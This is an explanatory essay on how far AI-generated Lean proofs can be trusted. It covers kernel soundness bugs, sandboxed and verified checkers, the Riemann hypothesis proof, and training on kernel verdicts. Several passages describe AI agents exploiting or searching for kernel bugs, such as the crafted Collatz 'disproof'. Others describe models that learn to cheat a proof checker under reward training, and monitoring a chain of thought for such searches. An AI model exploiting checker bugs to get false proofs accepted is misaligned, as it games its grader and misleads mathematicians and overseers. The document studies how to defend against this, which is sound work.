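In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the author of a proof dropped out because a sound kernel can't accept a proof of a false claim. If the kernel can err, the author's contribution stays in. Write π for the probability that a person gave the claim beforehand, c for the chance that the author produces a valid, accepted proof if the claim is true, and f for the chance that the kernel accepts a bad proof from this author if the claim is false:

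```
                               π × c
P(claim | accepted) = -----------------------
                       π × c + (1 − π) × f
```

Suppose someone thinks a conjecture has a 10 percent chance of being true (π = 0.1) and the author has a 1 percent chance of proving it if it is true (c = 0.01). An author who tries only to prove the conjecture might run into a kernel bug by accident once in a million times (f = 10⁻⁶). Once the kernel accepts the proof, the probability that the conjecture is true rises to about 0.999. For an author who searches for bugs, f might be 10⁻³, and the probability rises only to about 0.53. These numbers are made up, but the same verdict from the same kernel can justify very different levels of confidence depending on whether the author was searching for bugs.

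The checker's acceptance of a proof multiplies the odds that the claim is true by c/f. Here the odds start at 1 to 9. Acceptance of the first author's proof multiplies them by 10,000, and acceptance of the second author's multiplies them by 10.

Proofs of very hard problems are therefore the most exposed to checker errors. If the first author's chance of proving the conjecture were one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the odds would again rise only tenfold, to a probability of 0.53, even though this author never looked for a bug. A famous conjecture deserves more checking than a routine lemma, even when both proofs come from the same honest source.

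The number of attempts matters too. Suppose the first author makes 10,000 independent attempts, each with the same chances as before, and publishes any proof the kernel accepts. If the conjecture is true, at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed. If it is false, there is about a 1 percent chance that the kernel wrongly accepts at least one proof. The probability that the conjecture is true, given an accepted proof, therefore falls from 0.999 to about 0.92.

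For most human authors, f is probably tiny. Only code that sends material directly to the kernel or interferes with it could trigger the July bugs, and an ordinary proof, such as a student's proof that n² + n is even, doesn't need to do either.

The right value is harder to judge for AI models. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is useful evidence because he works for the organisation that develops Lean and has followed these bugs closely, but a successful exploit might go unnoticed. Training that rewards accepted proofs could also make a model more likely to look for bugs.

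As with mistranslated statements, the model's stated reasoning is useful here. If its chain of thought shows it looking for mistakes in the kernel's source code, an overseer should assume a much larger f. A chain of thought that never mentions the kernel, however, provides little reassurance.

### Checking the proof away from the code that built it

An overseer who can't estimate f for a particular model can try to lower f for every author. The simplest way is to separate the proof from the programs in its file. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own computer, he put it in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. Such code could also tamper with Lean and make it display a false verdict.

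After its own sandboxed build, Comparator exports the finished proof as plain data containing no executable code. A fresh kernel outside the sandbox reads the data, and no program in the original file can reach that kernel.

According to the developers' classification, this would have stopped three of the five soundness bugs fixed in the August 10 release. It can't help when the data itself causes the kernel to make an error, as in the Collatz case.

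In response to that case, some people proposed that Lean restrict what programs inside a file can do. De Moura calls this misguided. A determined attacker could write the stored proof files directly, without using Lean's language, so the kernel has to reject bad material regardless of its source.

### Using more than one checker

A second kernel helps if it rejects bad proofs that the first accepts. Let q be the chance that the second kernel accepts a bad proof that the first has accepted. The chance that both accept a bad proof is then f × q. The table shows the case of the author who searches for bugs, with f = 10⁻³ and the other numbers as before, assuming that the second kernel accepts every valid proof.

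| Chance that the second kernel is fooled too (q) | Probability that the claim is true after both accept |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 100% | 53% |

The first row follows from treating the two kernels as independent and equally reliable. Events in 2026 suggest that q is often larger, for several reasons.

Kernels can share code. Lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's kernel, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had carried that part over from it. Kernels can also share libraries. The memory error in Lean's runtime did not affect nanoda, which doesn't use that runtime, but it could affect another kernel that does. Two programmers can also make the same mistake independently, which may be how nanoda and the official kernel came to accept the same bogus proof in August.

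Using two kernels with unrelated bugs gives much less protection against a generator that can look for a bug in each and combine them, although finding two is still more work than finding one. The file behind the Collatz "disproof" was built to exploit two unrelated bugs that an honest author would almost never have run into at once.

Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, is sceptical of the whole approach. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), published two days after the Collatz fix, he writes that he knows of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He adds that storing full proofs for rechecking takes a lot of memory.

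Later evidence weakens his first point. De Moura reported on August 1 that nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam's search found, and it also rejected the two false proofs by the OpenAI agent. These cases show that q is well below 100 percent. But researchers produced them to test the kernel, so they don't show that a second checker has ever exposed a bad proof that someone was relying on.

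Paulson's remedy is a simpler logic. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated type definitions, and the Collatz bug was in the code for those rules. Isabelle and the related systems HOL Light and HOL4 construct such definitions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. This is laborious for the developers, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though Paulson says it has had far fewer than some other systems.

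Lean's developers have taken up part of this idea. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models rebuilds Lean's complicated definitions from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions behave the same way. It rejected both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs. The developers are also simplifying the logic to make new kernels easier to write. A public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena now holds 36 checkers, though fewer may be independent, since some could share code.

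### Checkers that carry a soundness proof

Testing kernels and comparing them can reveal bugs but can't rule them out. A verified checker comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Machine Logic names Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped create, as the best choice for anyone mainly concerned with soundness.

Breitner first tried a slightly different approach for Lean. On July 30 he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on sets. Each accepted proof would come with its own justification, so nobody would have to prove anything about the checker as a whole. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

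His next attempt, con-leche, is a kernel written in Lean with a single proof that covers everything it accepts. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura, the proof establishes that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, using the kind of translation from types to sets described earlier. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of `False`.

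Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using roughly 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. It was one of the tools people used to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. An AI model wrote the proof, so it is also another certificate from a generator whose f nobody knows. These weaknesses matter much less than they would for an ordinary theorem, because people can recheck the proof with other kernels, and a faulty proof would do damage only if con-leche itself also had a bug that a later author could exploit.

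A proof about an algorithm doesn't cover the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's too, so a bad proof would have to get past two separate sets of supporting software. A single Lean command now runs the official kernel and the four additional ones on the same project.

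Philipp applies a similar approach to solvers, without trusting the solvers or the AI agents that write the code. A solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate. Agents write the specification first, and independent reviewers examine it. The specification is then frozen, so the agents that write the checker can't make their task easier by changing it. The project also keeps a list of everything a user still has to trust.

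Size is the main obstacle to checking every proof this way. De Moura writes that the current method for external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, while one recent project has more than 50 million, and some in the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion. AI writes much of this code, so the proofs that are hardest to recheck are often those where the generator's behavior matters most.

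### A bet on the next bad proof

In 2026, two formal-methods specialists made a public bet on whether, within a year, someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find. For the proof to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it and discuss it on the community's forum. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong formal statement. The loser will give $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

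The person betting that it will happen has a background in cybersecurity. He expects AI companies to train models heavily on theorem proving and the models to learn to cheat. He also thinks security work teaches humility, because attackers keep finding routes nobody had considered, including some that exploit the physics of computer chips.

His opponent writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. He agrees that more kernel bugs will turn up and that some model will exploit one, but thinks experienced people will notice quickly. A false proof has to contain something unusual, and Lean offers many ways to inspect a file. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Reviewers can also study the exported data safely, since it can't run anything on their machines.

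In the Collatz case, the bug report came three days after Kumar's publication, but people who reviewed the file could tell that it was cheating, and so could Claude. The case therefore doesn't settle the bet. Both bettors assume that f is above zero for a capable model, but they disagree about whether human reviewers would make up for it.

Those reviewers would have to look inside the proof, which the kernel was supposed to make unnecessary. Their task would be easier than refereeing a paper, because they could look for suspicious code without having to follow the mathematics. It would still get harder as the proof got longer. The bettor who trusts the reviewers says he worries about an exploit hidden in a very large file, because AI models can now easily produce 100 million lines.

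## Proofs whose explanation is wrong, different or missing

People can search a long Lean file for an exploit without following the mathematics, but those who want to know why the theorem is true will usually turn to a paper in ordinary language. The kernel checks only the formal proof, not the paper, so the theorem can be beyond doubt while the written argument contains a mistake or proves something slightly different. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for which nobody had written a readable argument.

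Bastounis and colleagues separate two tasks, both called autoformalisation. In the narrower one, the AI receives a theorem that people have already stated correctly in Lean, along with a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any Lean proof that compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. The broader task is to translate a whole text so that every definition, lemma and step keeps its meaning. "Formalised in Lean" can describe either, but only success at the broader task supports the written argument.

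### A wrong proof and a different proof

Their first example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the written proof they supplied uses the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the assertion that neither factor is negative. Those factors multiply to x³ + x² − x − 1, not the original expression, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. At x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the incorrect factorisation equals −1.

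They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a correct proof, for which it had worked out the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A Lean proof that uses it can be short:

```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
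```

The `ring` tactic confirms the factorisation by algebra, and the last line multiplies a square by a nonnegative number. `ring` would fail on the factorisation in the written proof, so the model could only produce a file that compiles by abandoning the argument it was supposed to translate. The Lean check is good evidence for the claim, but a reader who takes it as evidence for the written proof might reuse the wrong factorisation elsewhere.

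In the second example, both proofs are right. Here a matrix is a square table of numbers. Its trace is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal, and it is symmetric if the entry in row i and column j always equals the one in row j and column i. The claim is that if A is symmetric, the trace of A² is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that all entries of A off the diagonal become zero. The entries left on the diagonal are called eigenvalues. Changing coordinates doesn't change the trace, so the trace of A² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

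The Lean proof from GPT-6 Astra works with the original matrix. The trace of A² is the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, and each product is a square because A is symmetric. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written proof calculates the trace of A² as 9 + 1, while the Lean proof calculates it as 1 + 4 + 4 + 1.

The Lean proof never changes coordinates, so it would not have exposed an error in that step of the written proof. The written proof also explains how the trace relates to the eigenvalues, which the Lean proof shows are not needed for the result.

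### Four extra derivatives or five

OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time came with a paper and a Lean repository, which OpenAI described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found lemmas that don't match.

One of them concerns functions on a torus, which one can picture as a square where anything that leaves by one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. An operator N differentiates such a function in one fixed direction. Its inverse, N⁻¹, takes a function F whose average is zero and finds the function whose derivative in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can get. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G, or any of its derivatives up to order r, reaches. The two versions are:

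```
Paper:  ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The paper's version is stronger because it controls the result using four extra derivatives of F, while the Lean version uses five.

Both numbers come from the same kind of calculation. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made of two whole numbers. If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|ʳ. Taking m derivatives multiplies that by about |k|ᵐ, and applying N⁻¹ multiplies it by at most about one more factor of |k|. So if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, each wave ends up with size at most about 1/|k|³. These bounds have a finite sum, because the number of frequencies of a given size grows only in proportion to that size. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that requires one more derivative and gives a bound of about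 1/|k|⁴, which also has a finite sum.

By this calculation the paper's bound seems right, but no kernel has checked the calculation, so a reader has to follow it to confirm the bound. The mismatch doesn't affect the main theorem, which the Lean code proves using the weaker bound.

The second mismatch is more substantial and concerns a bound on a pressure term, which helps to show that two candidate solutions are the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, so the two bounds are hard to compare. The methods differ too, since for one step the paper cites a published theorem while the Lean proof uses simpler facts. This may be because a Lean proof can use only theorems that someone has formalised.

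Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they ask that it get the same peer review as any other. The two mismatches they report don't show how common the problem is in a paper of more than 120 pages. GPT-6 Astra agreed with them about both, but they had told it in the prompt that they suspected a mismatch, so its agreement adds little. The main evidence for the mismatches is the Lean code, which anyone can compare with the paper.

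### Whether faithful translation is harder than the halting problem

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect mistranslation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful autoformalisation is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for any computer program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this.

The argument uses an odd textbook passage. Its author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in ten variables, n and x₁ to x₉, and picks one, p. They then define N as the least natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉, set r = 1/(N + 1), and note that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

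The remark is trivial if r exists, but for some polynomials it doesn't. A smaller example is p = x₁ + x₂ − n. Whatever n is, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation, so no n qualifies and N does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean can still accept a translation, because the library function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The Lean version therefore sets N to 0 and r to 1, and proves the identity for a number that the author never defined.

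They think a faithful translator would refuse such passages and translate the others. They prove that no program can always tell which passages to refuse, even with a device that can determine whether any program halts. More elaborate versions of the passage make this task even harder, and there is no limit to how hard it can get.

The theorem is sound, but it establishes less than its headline suggests, because it treats deciding whether r exists as part of translating the passage. A translator doesn't have to settle that question first, whether the textbook is being translated into French or Lean. The Lean version can state the identity under the explicit assumption that some n qualifies, or leave the existence of N as a `sorry`. Either way, the gap in the original text stays visible, and only someone who wants to prove that N exists has to fill it.

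The theorem also concerns an infinite family of passages as a whole, so it doesn't limit how well a program can translate a particular paper. For similar reasons, no program can decide the truth of every arithmetic statement, but AI systems still prove many of them. An author who defines a number normally gives a reason why it exists, and Lean can check a translation of that reason.

None of this explains the two Navier–Stokes mismatches, since everything in those lemmas is well defined. Bastounis and colleagues give a better explanation elsewhere in the paper. When compiling is the only test of success, the AI keeps revising its Lean proof until one version passes, using the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to pass. If the written proof is right but awkward to formalise, departing from it is often quicker.

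They add that translating the Lean proof back into English and comparing the translation with the original text doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone would then have to check that the translation matches the Lean code and makes the same argument as the original.

Experience is a stronger reason than the theorem to expect trouble with whole texts. In spring 2026 Meta reported that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. One Lean user looked at the translation of one book and could not find a statement without a fatal error. Another found that, in algebraic geometry, the AI had apparently proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems.

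### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, this function is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it has a standard extension to every s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

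On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files and a four-page announcement. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge looked at one whose first theorem began by stating that a number different from ½ is either greater or less than ½, and he decided to publish the Lean code without a written version.

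Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The criteria were the four questions that Buzzard had posted on Xena nine days earlier:

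1. The statement is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and all obtained the same export of the proof as plain data.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is the one in Mathlib.
4. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof, including Breitner's con-leche.

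Two number theorists published detailed records of their checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted results from the day of the release. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finished a day later.

| Check | Sutherland, 20 November | Rubinstein, 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| All 175,187 files compile | Yes | Yes |
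| Axioms used | The standard three | The standard three |
| Official kernel rechecks every file | Accepted | Accepted |
| nanoda | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads | Accepted |
| con-leche | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads | Not among the checks |
| lean4lean | Accepted | Not among the checks |

Sutherland's record also contains some apparent failures, but none counts against the proof, because no checker found a wrong step. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean stopped without a verdict because they did not support one kind of type definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

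Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's software helped check a proof that Anthropic's model had written. If the only evidence had been a message from Claude reporting success, readers would have had to trust the model that wrote the proof. But Sutherland published the exported proof with a digital fingerprint, and Rubinstein published his scripts. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks with different software, and others did.

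Torres describes a second proof of the generalised hypothesis that appeared on the same day. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft without AI, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft on 20 November, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models. Masullo wrote the draft for people to read, and an expert had been reading it for months, but its correctness was not nearly certain, as that of Alpöge's code was after a day.

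### What was still missing

In their statement, the communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof and left others to explain its ideas. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. According to Torres's summary, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes had predicted in *Quanta* that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, gave the best-known account of why this would leave them dissatisfied. His 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* argues that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way of doing it. He thought the dispute over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem reflected a wish to understand why the theorem held, and that few people doubted it was true. If that is right, the kernel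 could settle Tymoczko's worry about computer proofs without providing the understanding people wanted.

Mathematicians made a similar complaint about AI in a September 2026 declaration, which 25 Fields medallists initiated and Bastounis and colleagues quote. It describes solving problems as a way to reach conceptual understanding and warns that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas.

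Tao's blog post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the day of Alpöge's release, ranks three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". First is a proof about the Euler equations for fluids, which had a human-readable paper. Second is a Navier–Stokes proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, separate from OpenAI's, whose strategy was broadly clear but which still needed a properly written paper. The Riemann proof is last because it existed only in Lean. All three came with Lean code, so the ranking reflects a difference that a kernel check doesn't measure. Tao expected the third to take some time to digest, though he noted that people could at least ask its human author.

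One practical reason to digest a proof is reuse. A number theorist may want a fact that the proof establishes along the way, or a variant of it for some other function. Finding it among 17 million lines is hard, and Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the 175,187 files contained comments. Jay also reports that the final argument takes up 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib had lacked. These could be useful in other proofs if people can find them and trust how they are defined.

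A proof may also leave out what a specialist wants to know. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, points out that a later, shorter version of the proof relies on a positive number without computing it. The theorem only needs the number to be positive, but someone who wants to extend the method might need its value.

Teaching needs examples, but a formal proof doesn't. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also left this work undone. Buzzard had funding to formalise part of the theorem, and had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to build a document in which people could explore the proof. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic would do this for him.

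AI proofs also raise questions of credit. Dehaye had worked on the zeta function about fifteen years earlier and was using AI agents to build a shorter reading of the proof when Anthropic published its own. His first reaction was to release everything he had, to establish that his work came first and that a person was behind it. Thurston had described something similar among human mathematicians. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, faster than he could explain them. Others left the field, though interesting questions remained. He thought this was partly because newcomers found the papers hard to learn from and partly because they saw little credit left to earn. He later put more effort into explaining his methods, and other people built on them.

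### Shorter versions of the same theorem

Alpöge expected short arguments to follow quickly, and the code did shrink fast. Volunteers first tried to delete what the proof didn't use. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite in two editions. The counts below combine the figures of Dehaye and Jay.

| Version | Files | Lines of code only | All lines |
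|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 175,187 | – | 17,507,967 |
| Volunteers' trimmed version, 26 November | – | – | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 801 | about 300,000 | 477,927 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 792 | about 76,000 | about 113,000 |

The reported reductions in length depend on which lines are counted and which version is the baseline. Jay's headline figure of 99.56 percent compares every line of the original with only the code lines of the compact edition. If all lines are counted in both, the reduction is about 99.35 percent, or about 155 times shorter. Dehaye describes the readable edition as 29 times shorter, which fits a comparison with the volunteers' trimmed version. The readable edition is about 37 times shorter than the original.

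Rubinstein checked the compact edition from scratch. Its theorem statements are identical to the original's, and all six kernels he used accepted it. The rewrite replaced almost all of the proof without reducing confidence in the theorem, because the new check doesn't depend on the old one. An editor who shortened a long written proof this much would have had to persuade referees again.

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that how understandable a proof is depends in large part on its size. Letovsky measures size relative to a shared library, so an argument gets shorter when it can use concepts everyone already knows. It also gets shorter when the author names a pattern that would otherwise recur. On this account, the rewrite was progress towards understanding, because the original was much longer than its underlying argument.

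The two editions suggest that size is not all that matters, as Letovsky acknowledges. The edition intended for readers has about four times as much code as the compact one, not counting its documentation and reading guide. People may need intermediate steps that the shortest possible proof would omit. The readable edition has also been hard to condense further. Dehaye reports that volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into it by 27 November, and that its length barely changed.

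### Guides to a finished proof

Rubinstein also set out to explain the proof. His working guide for the zeta function reached 164 pages the day after the release and 265 pages a day later. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of classical number theory.

The outline of the argument is fairly clear. An illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), maps it as 14 components and also sums it up in three stages:

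1. The proof shows that a certain weighted sum over primes, measured against its expected value, stays below about x^(1/2 + ε) on long stretches of numbers x, where ε can be as small as one likes. This is the hard part. It uses chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and the chains are about √x links long.
2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would force the sum above that limit somewhere on such a stretch, so no zero lies to the right of ½.
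3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, apart from the ones at the negative even numbers, so none lies to the left either.

The atlas also reports that kernels have checked the later stages separately, with the limit in the first stage as an explicit assumption. This usefully connects an explanation with a certificate, because a reader can study a short formal statement such as "if the limit holds, the hypothesis follows" and know that this piece of the explanation is correct.

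The difficulty is in the first stage. Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Ten days later, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's rewrite. Holtz states in the abstract that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. As written arguments, both the guide and Holtz's derivation are still conditional.

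This casts no doubt on the theorem, since the Lean proof assumes none of these things. But the Lean proof supports one of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses only if that hypothesis matches something proved in the code. Someone has to check each match, just as someone had to check that the main theorem was the intended one. A mistaken match would not affect the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it would mislead readers about why the hypothesis is true. The guide also describes an older proof, which the volunteers have since replaced with a shorter one.

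Readable accounts of proofs may become easy to produce. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a blogger's complaint that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts. The blogger adds that someone asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one. Each such version is a new translation and, even if fluent, can contain the kind of error that GPT-6 Astra silently repaired in the cubic example.

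### How the model found the proof

If somebody completed Rubinstein's guide and every step matched the Lean code, the guide would correctly explain why the theorem holds. It would still not explain how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, because it is based on the finished code.

Some record of the search survives. Alpöge's announcement included a dated timeline that Claude had compiled after a search. He warned that where Claude was the expert, he was more or less paraphrasing its summary, which might make no sense. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original files, shows where each step of the timeline seems to appear in the code and grades the matches from clear to weak.

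Even a clear match between an explanation and the code doesn't establish how the proof was found. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea that the chains of theta lifts should be about √x links long, and the code contains chains of that length. But the code could be the same if Alpöge had thought of it himself, so it doesn't show whether the idea came from Claude. It also doesn't show when the idea came, or whether Claude reached it by analogy or after trying many other lengths.

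A result from August 2026 shows how much of the search for a proof can be missing from the final paper. Asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a new result about the share of zeros that lie on the line with real part ½. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended byproduct. Claude offered to write the findings up as a paper, and then produced a Lean version with a member of staff. All 650 ideas from the first round of the search had failed. A paper about the successful route can be entirely accurate without mentioning them, but they would be useful to a mathematician who wants to search in the same way.

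Human authors also leave out their failures, and Reichenbach had people in mind when he separated discovery from justification. But readers can ask a human author what happened. If they ask a model, the reply is new text, which may describe a good way to reach the result instead of the way the model reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when asked how it added 36 and 59.

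## What training on checked proofs rewards

Developers can use a proof checker's verdicts to train a model as well as to check its results. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. If the task is to prove a formal theorem, the checker's kernel can be the grader. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, the system that closed small gaps for its Erdős agent, on Lean's verdicts.

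Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore how the model found the proof. The method matters during training, though, because training changes how the model writes later proofs. If a model reached an accepted proof through a bad habit, the reward may strengthen that habit along with the model's mathematical skill.

Process-based supervision evaluates the steps a system takes, while outcome-based supervision evaluates only its final result. A kernel's verdict can count as either, because the kernel checks every step of the submitted proof but nothing the model did before submitting it.

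### Marking the working or the answer

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first lengthy comparison of feedback on final answers with feedback on each step. It used school mathematics, with no kernel to check the working. The two kinds of feedback produced about the same number of right answers, but models that got feedback only on answers more often reached them through wrong working. The paper's best methods cut the share of right answers with faulty working to 3.4 percent, from 14.0 percent in the best earlier results.

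Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) studied harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained reward models to score solutions and used them to pick the best of many solutions written by a language model. One reward model, trained on about 800,000 individual steps that people had labelled, picked a correct solution to 78 percent of the test problems, clearly beating a reward model trained only on final answers.

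Both projects relied on people, or on models imitating people, to judge steps written in ordinary language. A kernel checks every line of a formal proof with little computation.

### Two ways to classify a kernel's verdict

It is reasonable to call a kernel's reward process-based, because a model can't earn it by reaching a true conclusion through incorrect steps, the fault that Uesato and colleagues measured. The claim about x³ − x² − x + 1 from the previous section is true, but a Lean proof that used the wrong factorisation would earn nothing.

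One reason to call training on checked proofs outcome-based is that the proof is the model's final output. If a model factors n² + n immediately in one attempt and submits the proof, but in another first searches the kernel's source code for a bug, finds none, and then submits the same proof, both attempts earn the same reward. Common training methods such as GRPO, which compares a group of responses to the same problem, apply the reward to the whole response. The second attempt therefore reinforces the search for a bug as well as the factoring.

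A plain accept-or-reject reward also lacks the detail of the older step labels, which told the model which step was wrong.

Training on checked proofs is process-based in that it favours valid arguments. But overseers usually need to know whether it favours acceptable ways of working, because they worry about what a capable system does on the way to its result. In that respect the training is outcome-based, since the kernel's reward does not constrain how the model reaches a proof.

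### A training loop that scores each step

A checker can also score steps one at a time. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* with PROOF-R1, a system that trains models on logic problems written in English, each paired with a formal version of its premises. The checker is Z3, one of the solvers mentioned earlier, rather than a proof assistant's kernel.

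Suppose the premises are that every engineer has access to a building (p1), that Alex is an engineer (p2), that every manager has access (p3) and that Alex is not a manager (p4). A step in the model's proof looks like this:

```
{"id": "s1", "dependencies": ["p1", "p2"],
 "conclusion": "access(alex)",
 "rule": "IMPLICATION_ELIMINATION"}
```

The training loop then works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to the problem. Each contains some free-form thinking and then a list of steps like s1, the last of which names the chosen answer.
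2. For each step, a program gives Z3 the statements the step cites, together with the opposite of its conclusion. If these can't all be true at once, the conclusion follows. Here Z3 finds that p1 and p2 rule out "Alex has no access".
3. A conclusion that passes joins the premises as something later steps may cite. A step that cites a rejected conclusion fails.
4. Further checks establish whether the step really applies the rule it names and whether it adds anything new. The step then gets a score.
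5. The program traces back from the final answer through the steps it cites. Only these steps share the credit if the answer is correct.
6. Training makes high-scoring steps more likely, with the scores from the checks weighted three times as heavily as the credit for the answer.

| What the checks find | Score |
|---|---|
| The step is badly formed | 0 |
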